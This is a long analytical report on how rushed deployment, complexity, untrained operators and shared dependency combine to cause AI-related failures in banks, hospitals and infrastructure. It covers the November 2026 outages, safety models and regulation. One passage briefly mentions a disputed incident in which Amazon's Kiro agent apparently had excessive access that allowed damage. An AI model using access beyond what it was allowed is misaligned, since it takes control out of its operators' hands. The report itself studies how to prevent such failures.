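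Installing more patches causes more outages, even if each patch is fairly safe. Suppose an untested patch has a 1 in 500 chance of causing an outage (again an invented figure). A bank that installs 50 a month would expect an outage about every ten months. If AI raises the number to 1,000 a month, the bank would expect two outages a month, even if its engineers are as careful as before. Real patches have become numerous enough to need thousands of workers. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed, according to a CNBC report that Forlini cites.

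This shows that the conditions for such failures existed, but the evidence that patches caused these particular outages is weaker. Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said on 17 November that the evidence so far pointed towards "legitimate efforts to secure our systems". He called this assessment preliminary. He did not name any affected system or give technical findings in his statement, according to IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026).

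A spokesperson for Warner's team went further and told Fortune that badly installed patches were linked to the outages at the banks and the NSA. The Washington Sun, relying on unnamed sources, reported that bank chiefs and the NSA had told Congress the same thing. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes one of those sources, a congressional official, as saying that organisations were pushing through more patches at once than the system was designed for. All these reports come from people in or around Congress and may go back to the same briefings, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

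The organisations' public statements are compatible with the explanation but don't confirm it. The NSA cited routine maintenance, which can include installing patches. It didn't mention AI, and it said its most important capabilities had kept running. JPMorgan Chase's software bug could have arrived in a patch or any other update. To settle the matter, the bank would have to publish which change introduced the bug, why its engineers made it and how they tested it.

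Microsoft came closest to publicly admitting that a fix had caused an outage. It traced part of the problem to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer, according to the Associated Press. But AP didn't report whether the fix addressed a security flaw or whether AI had found the flaw. The installation had also begun months earlier, so it is a weak example of a last-minute rush. The ground stop fits the explanation least, because the technician was installing new equipment rather than patching software.

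The outages may not all have the same explanation. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that they had very little in common and nothing to do with AI-written code. She compared them to a broken traffic light that eventually gridlocks a whole district. At Microsoft, for example, servers became overloaded during the recovery.

Americans sent the outage tracker Downdetector nearly 6 million problem reports in the week to 16 November, the most in a year. But it recorded only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five. Even if all three fell within the same week, that could be chance, because three outages at random times in a month would do so about one time in seven. The number of reports reflects how many people the outages affected, so it is better evidence of their severity than of a new common cause.

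### Careless patching or a necessary cost?

If patches did cause some of the outages, that was "a failure of implementation", according to Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY. He told Forlini that the AI finds a flaw in seconds but may not predict what else will break when someone fixes it. The person who approves the patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects. On this view, the outages were avoidable, and organisations should have understood how their systems were connected before they sped up.

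Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance disagrees. He thinks organisations need a period of heavy patching, which should ease once they have fixed the underlying problems. He compares it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which disrupts traffic but is much better than letting the bridge collapse. But he also says staff don't always have time to test every update fully, which gives Shah some support.

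Whether a bank should test a patch before installing it depends on the flaw the patch fixes. Suppose an outage costs the bank $10 million, and a week of testing cuts the chance that a patch causes one from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,000. Testing then saves $15,000 per patch on average, but it leaves the flaw open for that week. If attackers have a 1 in 10,000 chance of using the flaw in that time to do $100 million of damage, the delay costs $10,000 on average, so the bank should test. If AI raises that chance to 1 in 2,000, the delay costs $50,000, and the bank should install the patch immediately and accept the occasional outage.

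Steinhauer's view is therefore most convincing for serious flaws that attackers can easily reach. Shah's is more convincing when an organisation rushes out every patch because an AI tool has listed all the flaws, including minor ones in systems that outsiders can't reach. A bank can also install an urgent patch on a few machines first, which takes hours rather than a week. If the banks skipped even that step, the outages would look more like carelessness, but it isn't clear from the public accounts whether they did.

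This haste differs from most of the pressure described earlier, in which firms test too little because delay hurts them, while much of the harm from failures falls on others. A bank that patches quickly is trying to protect its own customers. Competition may still affect how many engineers it will pay for. David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, told Walker that organisations were cutting tests and safeguards to operate faster and more cheaply, but he was describing a general trend, not the cause of any one outage.

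| Risk factor | Ground stop | Microsoft | Banks and the NSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to deploy quickly | Suggested, because the technician pressed on after one failed attempt, though nobody has said why | Silent | Suggested, because officials describe a rush to install patches |
| Complexity | Shown, because work at one site disrupted 17 centres | Shown, because a bug, heavy traffic and reduced capacity combined | Suggested, because officials say the patches strained the systems |
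| Untrained operators | Suggested, because the technician didn't know about the fibre fault and Duffy says staff lacked the means to monitor the network | Silent | Silent |
| Shared dependency | Shown, because the centres share one network | Shown, because many organisations use the same email service | Silent |

The entry on operators in the ground stop is particularly uncertain. A well-trained technician can still miss a fault if his equipment doesn't show it. Duffy told senators that it was hard to find people with the specialised skills for such work, which suggests a shortage of expertise but is little evidence about this technician. He was also installing a router, not supervising an AI system.

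### What the two cases share

Before both the MAX crashes and the ground stop, an earlier problem gave people a chance to prevent the failure. A Lion Air crew fought MCAS the evening before the first crash, and L3Harris's first installation attempt failed about three weeks before the ground stop. Each time, somebody got past the immediate problem without finding its cause. The pilots who took over the Lion Air jet didn't know what had really happened on the previous flight, and the technician at El Dorado didn't know why the router wouldn't configure.

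People had also changed one part of a system without fully checking its effect on the rest. Boeing gave MCAS more power but kept its earlier assumptions about how quickly pilots would react. L3Harris put a new router on an old network. If the patching explanation is right, some of the banks' engineers repaired one program and broke another that depended on it.

The failures left people with very different options. The FAA could stop departures and let the aircraft already in the air land, because the network was still partly working. The MAX pilots could not pause and had only minutes to understand a problem that nobody had trained them for. The ground stop affected far more people than the crashes, but the harm was mostly cancelled flights and lost time. A vital service that can stop safely may therefore tolerate a fault that would be deadly in one that has to keep running.

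The MAX crashes also had a proven common cause, whereas the November outages probably had several. Neither case is clearly an AI failure. MCAS followed fixed rules, so investigators could work out exactly why a sensor reading moved the tail, which would be much harder with a language model. If the patching explanation is right, the AI correctly found real flaws, and the damage came from how people responded. A hospital deciding how far to trust an AI triage score can learn more from the MAX, where operators had to overrule software they didn't understand. The November outages are the closer comparison for a hospital deciding how quickly to install the fixes its AI recommends.

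The House committee published its final report on the MAX 18 months after the second crash. Several of its most revealing details came from internal documents that nobody outside Boeing had seen when the crashes happened. Investigators have had only three weeks to study the November outages, and the banks have released no comparable records.

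## Can the combined effect of the four factors be calculated?

The combined effect can be calculated roughly, which is useful for comparing situations. The result is a poor forecast, partly because the factors change one another. At Boeing, for example, commercial pressure was a reason to avoid simulator training. An analyst who estimated the effects of commercial pressure and poor training separately would have missed that the pressure contributed to the poor training.

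### How the factors feed one another

The four factors form six pairs. In one pair, managers in a hurry cut training because a course is easier to postpone than a launch. Deployers may also gain from leaving staff unprepared. One expert in the survey by Saeri and colleagues commented that deployers have incentives not to use the existing methods for reducing overreliance. In turn, staff who know little about a system are less likely to object that it isn't ready.

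Haste also leaves less time to test how parts work together, and complexity makes those tests take longer. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) cites an account of the Space Shuttle programme in which a faster launch schedule left less time for maintenance and testing.

A hospital buying in a hurry will probably choose the ready-made model that neighbouring hospitals already use, because the vendor has connected it to the same records system before. If 40 hospitals do this, they share a dependency that none of them planned, and the provider's release schedule determines when the model changes at all 40.

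The more complex a system is, the more training its operators need. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that people who supervise automation face problems that don't fit a set procedure, and that AI will make this worse. People who work with groups of AI agents increasingly have to coordinate them and check their work, according to *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026).

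A shared model also adds complexity by linking previously separate services. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on advanced AI in critical infrastructure, finds it plausible that such links speed up failures. A physical disturbance may take hours to spread between services, which gives operators time to respond, while software can pass on a bad decision almost at once. But a shared product can also reduce complexity if one well-tested connection replaces ten that hospitals built themselves.

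The last pair is shared dependency and untrained operators. If every hospital in a region uses the same triage tool, nurses throughout the region lose practice at the same task, and no neighbouring hospital can lend staff who still do it by hand. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* describes a loop in which long reliance on AI erodes skills, which in turn increases reliance. But one good training course can serve every hospital that uses the tool.

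These links are plausible, and the Boeing and Shuttle cases illustrate some of them. But their strength has not been measured, so the simplest calculation leaves them out.

### One site

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a site such as a waterworks meets 0.1 serious AI faults a year, or one a decade. Its operators miss 20% of them, and each missed fault stops the service for 4 hours. The average loss is:

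0.1 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.08 hours a year, or about 5 minutes

Now suppose that haste doubles the number of faults, poor training doubles the share that operators miss, and complexity doubles the repair time:

0.2 × 0.4 × 8 = 0.64 hours a year, or about 38 minutes

Doubling each figure makes the loss eight times as large. For the same reason, an improvement saves more time at the worse site. Halving the share of missed faults saves 0.32 hours a year there, compared with 0.04 at the better one.

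### A hundred sites

Shared dependency affects how many sites fail together, so it doesn't appear in that sum. In a group of 100 sites like the worse one, each site misses 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 faults a year. If their faults are independent, about eight single-site failures occur each year. At 8 hours per failure, the sites lose 64 site-hours a year. Two sites would be down at the same time only about once in 17 years, so a failed site can nearly always get help from a neighbour.

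If all 100 sites run the same model, one fault may reach all of them. If it does, and all the operators miss it together, all 100 sites fail at once and no neighbour can take over. Such failures would happen only once every 12.5 years on average, but each would total 800 site-hours, so the yearly average would still be 64.

The operators might not all miss the fault, even though they share the model. If each site's operators have an independent 60% chance of catching it, a shared fault that occurs every five years stops about 40 sites each time. The average is again 64 site-hours, but the 60 sites that caught the fault can help the others. If one of them spots it early and can quickly warn the rest, most of the failures may never happen.

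The average harm stays the same only if harm grows in proportion to the number of sites down. Harm may grow faster than that, because patients from closed emergency departments crowd into those still open. The last column of the table assumes that harm per hour grows with the square of the number of sites down, so an outage at two sites does four times as much harm as an outage at one.

| Case | How often | Sites down together | Site-hours lost a year | Units of harm a year |
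|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate faults | 8 times a year | 1 | 64 | 64 |
| Shared fault, operators independent | Every 5 years | About 40 | 64 | About 2,600 |
| Shared fault, all operators miss it | Every 12.5 years | 100 | 64 | 6,400 |

The calculation assumes that harm rises steeply, with the square of the number of sites down. If each site suffered only five times as much harm per hour when all 100 were down as when it was down alone, the last figure would be 320 units. Sharing may also shorten the repair, since the provider can fix one fault for everyone. If that cut the outage from 8 hours to 1, the harm would fall to 40 units, which is less than separate faults would cause.

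Bank regulators face a similar problem. A bank lowers its own chance of failure by spreading its investments, but many banks may spread them in similar ways. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* describes a conflict between the investments each bank prefers and those that best protect the system, which arises if regulators especially want to avoid several failures at once. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) likewise includes collective harm greater than the sum of individual harms among its criteria for systemic risk from AI.

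### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Multiplying averages can understate the loss even if each average is correct. Suppose half the faults at the original site are easy and half are hard. Operators miss 10% of the easy faults, which take 2 hours each to repair, and 30% of the hard ones, which take 6 hours each. Overall, operators still miss 20% of faults, and the average repair time for all faults is 4 hours. But most of the faults they miss are hard ones, so the true loss is 0.1 hours a year instead of 0.08. Complexity probably has this effect, because a fault whose symptoms appear far from its cause is both harder to notice and slower to fix.

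Several factors may also affect the same figure. Nuclear engineers have long faced this problem when estimating how often operators make mistakes. One of their methods, SPAR-H, starts with a basic error rate and multiplies it by a value for each of eight factors, including training, complexity and available time. If operators miss 20% of faults and three factors each double that share, the result is 160%, which is impossible. A newer method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adds the increases for most factors. Each doubling then adds 20 percentage points, giving 80%.

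Experts haven't settled whether the factors' effects should be added or multiplied. For *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* (2023), Baweja, Coles and colleagues interviewed eight specialists, who generally said that multiplying, the usual method, was a historical convention. The studies that had examined the question favoured adding. However, all but one of the specialists thought the factors probably depend on each other, which could be a reason to multiply. Groth's *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors* used statistical analysis to look for combinations of conditions that raise the chance of human error beyond their separate effects.

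The most serious mistake is to treat failures as independent when they have a common origin. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* gives the example of the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, when the plant's vent scrubber, flare tower, water spouts and refrigeration unit were all out of operation. Multiplying their separate failure rates would make this look like a very unlikely coincidence, but the book traces it to engineering and management decisions with common causes. The beta-factor method corrects for shared causes among similar components, but someone still has to estimate what fraction of failures have a shared cause.

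The basic rates are also unknown. In the example where all 100 sites fail together every 12.5 years, there is a 45% chance that a decade passes without a failure. After such a decade, a regulator might conclude that the shared model was safer than separate ones, which would have produced about 80 small failures.

Incident reports don't fill this gap. NASA states that the voluntary aviation safety reports it collects can't be used to estimate how often incidents occur in total, as *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes. For AI, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) considers database counts a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so many cases go unreported. A lower bound can show that a problem exists, but not whether a site has 0.1 faults a year or 1.

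Finally, a single multiplication gives the expected loss at only one moment. Suppose the waterworks goes ten years without a failure, and its managers take each safe year as a reason to cut a little more training. If the share of missed faults rises by 2 percentage points a year, it goes from 20% to 40% over the decade. The expected loss doubles, even though the AI hasn't changed and there have been no failures.

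### Rasmussen's drift towards the boundary

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen thought this kind of gradual change explained many major accidents. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes an organisation's work as moving about in a space with three boundaries, beyond which the organisation goes bankrupt, the workload becomes unacceptable, or operation is no longer safe.

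Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to do their jobs to avoid overload. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the safety boundary. Staff vary their methods from day to day, so an organisation that operates close to the boundary may eventually cross it through ordinary behaviour.

Backup protections can hide the drift, because when staff skip one check, the others remain and nothing happens. In the imaginary hospital, the IT staff might test updates less thoroughly because nurses review the scores, while the nurses review fewer scores because IT tests the updates. Each group's shortcut is safe only if the other group still does its checks in full.

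Rasmussen illustrates this with the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. People responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers, timetable and harbour had each made decisions that contributed to the accident, and none of them could easily see the whole situation. He writes that the accidents at Zeebrugge, Bhopal and Chernobyl followed a steady movement towards danger under pressure to cut costs, and were not caused by "a coincidence of independent failures". He concludes that preventing the act that triggered such an accident would probably only have delayed it until something else triggered it.

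Rasmussen offers a way to watch for this movement rather than a probability. Organisations should identify the limits of safe operation, make them visible to the people doing the work and let them practise near those limits. For example, a grid controller's screen could show how much spare capacity remains, and a hospital could track how many low scores its nurses recheck. Safety campaigns help only while they continue, because the pressure to save money and effort never stops. Wider safety margins may not last either, since people tend to use them up.

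Rasmussen's account fits the accidents he chose, but drift is easier to recognise after a disaster than before one. Many organisations cut costs for years without an accident, and he doesn't estimate how many. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned his account into a computer simulation, which reproduced the drift under pressure for better performance. This shows that his reasoning is consistent, but not how fast a real hospital or power company drifts.

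### Leveson's analysis of control

Leveson builds on Rasmussen's work but puts more emphasis on how engineers design a system. She treats an accident as a failure to control the system, whether or not any component has broken. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a manager, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The controller has a model of the process's current state. An accident can happen when that model is wrong, even if the controller acts sensibly on it.

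Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. To restart a reactor after maintenance, operators were heating it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone believed couldn't react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had shown that it couldn't, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

The operators had no training in starting up the plant, and the control software gave them little help. They mistook alarms and pressure swings for part of a normal start and added more heat. An automatic device then closed to keep liquid out of the exhaust gas system, as its designers intended, but this also trapped the gas. The pressure rose until the reactor exploded.

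The protective devices worked as designed, so multiplying their failure rates would not have revealed the danger. Complexity and poor training contributed together, and the designers and operators shared a false belief.

Leveson's method for finding such dangers in advance, called STPA, has four steps. Applied to the imaginary triage software, they might look like this:

| Step | Example from the triage software |
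|---|---|
| Define the losses and hazards | A patient dies because a critically ill person waits too long |
| Draw who controls what, and with what feedback | The vendor updates the software, the software ranks patients, and the nurse can change the ranking |
| Find control actions that could be unsafe | The software gives a low-risk score to a patient whose blood pressure nobody has measured |
| Work out how each could happen | The software fills in a normal value, and the nurse's screen doesn't show that the measurement is missing |

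The result is a requirement, not a probability. The software must not give a low-risk score until someone has measured the patient's blood pressure. Leveson defines risk by how well controls enforce such requirements. *Engineering a Safer World* argues that analysts have no sound way to assign a failure probability to a poor safety culture, so they either leave it out or invent a number. The book adds that if analysts knew enough to measure such a flaw, they would do better to fix it.

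Some evidence suggests that conventional analysis misses important interactions. Leveson describes an experienced team that examined part of a fertiliser plant with HAZOP, a standard method that looks for deviations from normal operation. The team listed 436 actions but missed a requirement for a valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. One plant can't show how often this happens. Leveson, who developed STPA, acknowledges that very few scientific studies have compared it with HAZOP.

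STPA doesn't show which problem to fix first. A hospital that finds 60 unsafe scenarios and can fix only ten still has to judge which are most likely and most harmful. Rough estimates can help with that choice if the hospital tries several values and checks whether the ranking changes.

### Attempts to measure the interactions

The following recent studies cover parts of the problem, but none estimates how all four factors combine. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) analysed 1,901 AI incidents from three public databases and labelled each by the type of risk, the AI involved, the kind of impact and the companies responsible. The labels don't record whether the deployer had rushed or the operators had any training.

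Researchers could try to recover such causes from the incident reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes work from 2024 that used language models to infer possible causes and arrange them in fault trees, which are diagrams of how smaller failures can lead to a larger one. But a model can't reliably infer poor training from a news article that doesn't mention training. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that the existing databases contain only what people have published or volunteered, and expects mandatory reporting to help investigators find causes.

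Even with complete reports of failures, researchers would also need data on the systems that didn't fail. Suppose 80 of 100 failures followed a rushed launch. If 80% of all launches were rushed, the failure rate would be the same for rushed launches as for others.

Simulations work around the shortage of data by assuming the rules. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) simulates how people's unaided skills change as they rely on AI, one of the feedback loops that multiplication leaves out. The paper describes its rules for learning and skill loss as deliberately simplified, and nobody has yet checked them against long-term data from real people. The simulation can show what would follow from an assumed rate of skill loss, but it can't determine the actual rate.

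Another approach is to collect existing findings about pairs of factors. *MORPHEUS* (2025) did this for human factors in cybersecurity, such as stress and personality. It drew on 172 publications and found 302 tested links between pairs of factors. Most of these should be read as associations rather than proven causes. A similar review for AI in vital services would cover only six pairs, but it would need studies that measured both factors in each pair.

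Measuring the combined effect directly would take a great deal of data. If each of the four factors is either present or absent, there are 16 combinations. At the better site's rate of 0.02 missed faults a year, researchers would need 500 site-years of operation to expect ten missed faults. Covering all 16 combinations would take 8,000 site-years, or 80 years at 100 sites. Worse combinations would produce failures faster, but even a tenth of that time, eight years, is longer than most AI models stay in use.

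Experiments could be quicker. Baweja and colleagues suggest testing factors three at a time to see how they interact. Researchers could vary time pressure, training and complexity in a simulated control room, plant errors in the AI's advice and count how many the operators miss. To include shared dependency, they would have to run the exercise at several sites at once, with the same fault at each.

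## Which measures reduce the risk, and what do they cost?

Because nobody has measured how the four factors combine, organisations have to choose countermeasures using evidence about one factor at a time. Most of that evidence comes from incidents in which a measure was missing, and it is weaker than evidence from a trial of the measure. Many measures also have side effects. For example, a second AI supplier makes a hospital less dependent on the first but gives its staff a more complex system to run.

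### Release gates, audits and liability

A release gate is a test that an AI system or update has to pass before it goes live. The deployer should set the pass mark before a launch date puts pressure on the decision. One such test is a silent trial, in which the software scores real patients but staff don't see the scores. Reviewers then compare a sample of the scores with what happened to those patients.

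Such a check can take as little as 25 hours, if reviewers spend five minutes on each of 300 random cases. If an update misranks 2% of patients, the chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. But if the fault affects only 1 patient in 1,000, the sample will contain no affected patient about 74% of the time. Reviewers should therefore test likely weaknesses too, for instance by deleting the blood pressure from 50 records and checking whether the software still gives low risk scores.

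Local testing can find problems such as missed cases and alert thresholds that don't suit a particular hospital, as it did with Epic's sepsis models. It is less certain that tested products fail less often, because the link between clinical evidence and recalls weakened when Ren and colleagues accounted for other differences between devices.

A gate delays useful products as well as faulty ones. It can also add complexity. If a hospital accepts updates only four times a year, the vendor will bundle more changes into each one, and engineers will have more possible causes to examine when something breaks.

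An outside audit lets people who don't gain from an early launch judge whether a system is ready. The Michigan study of Epic's first sepsis model worked like one, although Epic hadn't commissioned it. Auditors need enough time and access, which outside testers of the newest models often lack. An auditor who wants repeat business may also be lenient. If every provider hires the same few auditors, those auditors become a shared dependency, and the kinds of fault they miss can go unnoticed at every provider.

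Liability makes the provider pay for more of the harm. In the earlier example of a vendor with a rival, full liability raised testing from zero to four months. In practice, the effect depends on whether victims can trace their injuries to the software. From 9 December 2026, EU countries have to apply a revised Product Liability Directive, under which makers of software, including AI, can be liable for injuries from defects even if they weren't negligent. Insurance against such claims raises prices and may drive out small vendors, leaving hospitals with fewer suppliers.

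### Staged rollout, reversal and limits on agents

In a staged rollout, the vendor sends an update to a few customers first. The faulty triage update from the first example misranked 4 patients a day at each hospital. If the staff take a week to notice, it misranks 1,120 patients when all 40 hospitals have it, but 56 when only two do. Staging helps only if somebody at those two hospitals is looking for problems.

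Cloudflare's November 2025 outage is good evidence for staged releases, because the company staged its software releases but not the file that caused the outage. However, running two versions at once makes a fault harder to diagnose unless engineers can see which version each machine has. During the outage, the mixture of good and bad files misled Cloudflare's team. Staging also delays security fixes for the last customers to receive them.

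A deployer can limit how long a fault lasts by keeping the previous version ready and returning to it before looking for the cause. Staff need to rehearse this reversal, because an untested kill switch can itself cause a failure, as Cloudflare's did in December 2025. Reversal can't recover data that an agent has deleted if there is no backup, and it isn't possible if the provider has retired the old model. A hospital can ask for a contract that keeps the old version available for several months, though the provider will probably charge for it.

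Limits on an agent's access work even when its judgement is poor. Whether the agent or the user was at fault in the disputed incident involving Amazon's Kiro, neither could have done much damage without excessive access.

Having a second person approve an agent's changes takes time and can encourage automation bias. If an agent makes 100 changes a day and each review takes five minutes, reviewing them all takes more than eight hours, so reviewers will be tempted to approve changes without reading them. If only the ten that delete data or affect several systems need approval, reviewing takes 50 minutes. The agent can make the other changes alone as long as engineers can undo them.

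Sometimes a simpler tool is enough. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, AI didn't help experienced doctors find more polyps, so a clinic staffed by such doctors may gain little from it. Elsewhere, leaving AI out could mean giving up a large benefit, as Microsoft's diagnostic results suggest. A deployer can also combine AI with a simpler tool by adding a fixed rule, such as the earlier requirement for a measured blood pressure before any low risk score.

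### Drills and the authority to stop

In a drill without the AI, staff practise the whole job by hand. The evidence that drills prevent deskilling is indirect, but drills also expose practical problems, such as outdated paper forms. If 60 nurses each practise for four hours a year and their time costs $60 an hour, the hospital pays $14,400 a year. Simulated patients are safer because a live drill takes the AI's help away from real patients who need it. Switching off a live tool can also disrupt other software that uses its scores, so IT staff should try it on a test system first.

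Operators also need permission to stop the AI without calling a manager. If an hour without the triage tool does 1 unit of harm and an hour with a faulty tool does 20, stopping is the better choice once the chance of a fault exceeds 5%, long before anyone can be sure. If the nurses are out of practice and an hour without the tool does 5 units of harm, they should wait until the chance exceeds 25%. Drills make it safer to stop early because they keep nurses in practice at working without the tool.

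The FAA's precautionary ground stop and Waymo's delay in suspending its service both support stopping a system early, but false alarms cost money and can wear out staff. If all 40 hospitals stop the same tool on the same night, they may also have to divert ambulances to one another, which would spread the disruption.

### Supplier maps, fallbacks and second providers

A supplier map lists the AI systems each service uses, and the model, login service and cloud region each system depends on. Shelby proposes sorting these dependencies by how critical they are and how easily the firm could replace them. A program that writes discharge letters would rank low because staff can write the letters themselves. Emergency triage software with no practised alternative would rank near the top.

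Shelby also points out that the people who check AI for accuracy and fairness often work separately from those who plan for outages, and that the two groups rarely share a list of systems. A shared list costs little and lets them agree on how inaccurate the AI may become before they treat the service as failed, instead of measuring only downtime.

Financial firms in the EU must keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers. Regulators collected those registers to decide which suppliers were critical, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). This shows that a whole sector can map its dependencies, but not that the maps have prevented any outages. Making these maps takes staff time, and they go out of date when a vendor changes its own suppliers.

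A fallback can be a manual procedure, a simpler program or an older version of the AI. Testers should check that it takes over when the main system gives wrong answers, as well as when the main system is switched off. AWS's support site didn't bypass a broken account system that was still responding. The fallback also must not depend on the same services as the main system. Instructions for manual triage are useless if nurses can open them only through the cloud service that has failed.

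A second provider is usually the most expensive option. Form3, which supplies payment technology to British finance, runs its services across several cloud companies at once (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). That makes sense for a company whose whole business is one service that has to keep running. A hospital has less reason to take on the extra testing and upkeep, especially as a second AI model may make many of the same mistakes as the first.

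### The joint guidance on operational technology

In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC published guidance for organisations that bring AI into operational technology. Their partners were the NSA, the FBI and government cybersecurity agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance has four principles:

| Principle | Main advice | Factor it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
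| Understand AI | Learn how AI fails, train staff and agree with the vendor who is responsible for what | Untrained operators |
| Consider whether and how to use AI | Look at established tools first, and ask vendors what AI their products contain and how to disable it | Complexity and shared dependency |
| Establish governance and testing | Assign clear responsibility, test away from live equipment, and set thresholds for returning to a system without AI | Pressure to deploy quickly |
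| Build in oversight and fail-safes | Keep people involved in critical decisions, record what the AI does and plan how to bypass it | Complexity and untrained operators |

The agencies advise training operators to check the AI against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature, voltage or their own senses, and to know what to do when its output is wrong. They also want deployers to compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of real faults, since false alarms distract operators and can cause needless shutdowns.

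The agencies prefer systems that send data out of the control network for the AI to analyse, without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. An AI that can't control the valves can't move them by mistake, but it also can't respond to a fault directly. Where AI does control equipment, the agencies warn that a problem may grow before operators notice it. They recommend safety limits and independent sensors that prompt a person to step in, and a fail-safe that returns the process to conventional automation or manual control.

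The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They reason that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone, and that it can invent plausible but false information. They don't object to other AI in these systems, such as predictive maintenance models.

Language models have improved greatly since then, but higher accuracy doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a safety shut-off may fail no more than once in 10,000 emergencies. To be 95% confident that a model meets that standard, engineers would need about 30,000 realistic tests with no failures. They might manage this in a simulator, but they would have to show that the simulated emergencies resembled real ones, and repeat the tests whenever the provider changed the model. A fixed rule that closes a valve above a certain pressure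 is much easier to inspect.

The guidance includes a fictional plan for AI that predicts failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The plan sets targets before the purchase, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, so the buyer can later tell whether the tool worked. But it names only one risk of bad predictions, replacing equipment too early, although a missed failure could do far more damage.

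All the advice is voluntary, and the agencies give no figures for how much each measure costs or how well it works. A small waterworks may not have the recommended test equipment. The agencies also leave open whether tools that explain an AI's decisions are good enough for operational technology.

### Binding rules and voluntary commitments in December 2026

| Measure | Status | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
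| EU duty on AI literacy | Binding since February 2025, weaker since July 2026 | Providers and deployers |
| EU rules for high-risk AI | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers and deployers |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Binding since January 2025 | Financial firms and their critical technology suppliers |
| UK critical third parties regime | Binding on the first suppliers since July 2026 | Suppliers that the Treasury designates |
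| Joint guidance on operational technology | Voluntary | Deployers |
| NIST critical infrastructure profile | Voluntary, in development | Mainly deployers |
| White House commitments | Voluntary, first deadline 31 December 2026 | Six AI and technology companies |

The EU AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it triages emergency patients or serves as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep records and design the AI so that a person can understand, overrule and stop it. Deployers will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The maximum fine for breaching most of these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to EdLaw's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

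None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Lawmakers cited late technical standards and rising compliance costs. For civil aviation, officials must instead take the Act's requirements into account when they write aviation rules.

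The Omnibus also clarified that software used only for convenience or efficiency isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A vendor might call a pump maintenance model an efficiency tool, and a regulator might disagree because a missed fault could leave a hospital without water.

The delay may also encourage vendors to rush systems to market. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the start date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. That gives vendors a reason to launch by November 2027 and then avoid major improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

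The literacy duty already applies, but the Omnibus weakened it. Organisations originally had to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026 they have only had to take measures to help staff develop it, without guaranteeing any particular level. Lawmakers wanted to reduce the burden, particularly on smaller firms. The change probably matters less for safety than the delay to the oversight rules, because general knowledge of AI gives operators limited protection against its errors.

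**Suppliers to finance.** EU regulators named 19 critical technology suppliers under DORA on 18 November 2025. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft among them, and National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* lists IBM, Bloomberg and Orange. Regulators can request information from the suppliers, inspect their sites and issue recommendations, according to Infrastructure Brief.

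The UK has designated nine suppliers. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle came under the regime on 13 July 2026, and the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November. Google and Microsoft develop AI models as well as renting out computers, but specialist AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic aren't on the list. A bank that uses their models through a designated cloud company may get some indirect protection, though the oversight covers only services that are important to the whole financial system.

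Regulators can require the suppliers to test severe scenarios and report incidents, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. Banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports that the regulators are asking for views until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of this oversight. If suppliers have to pay, they may pass the cost on to the banks.

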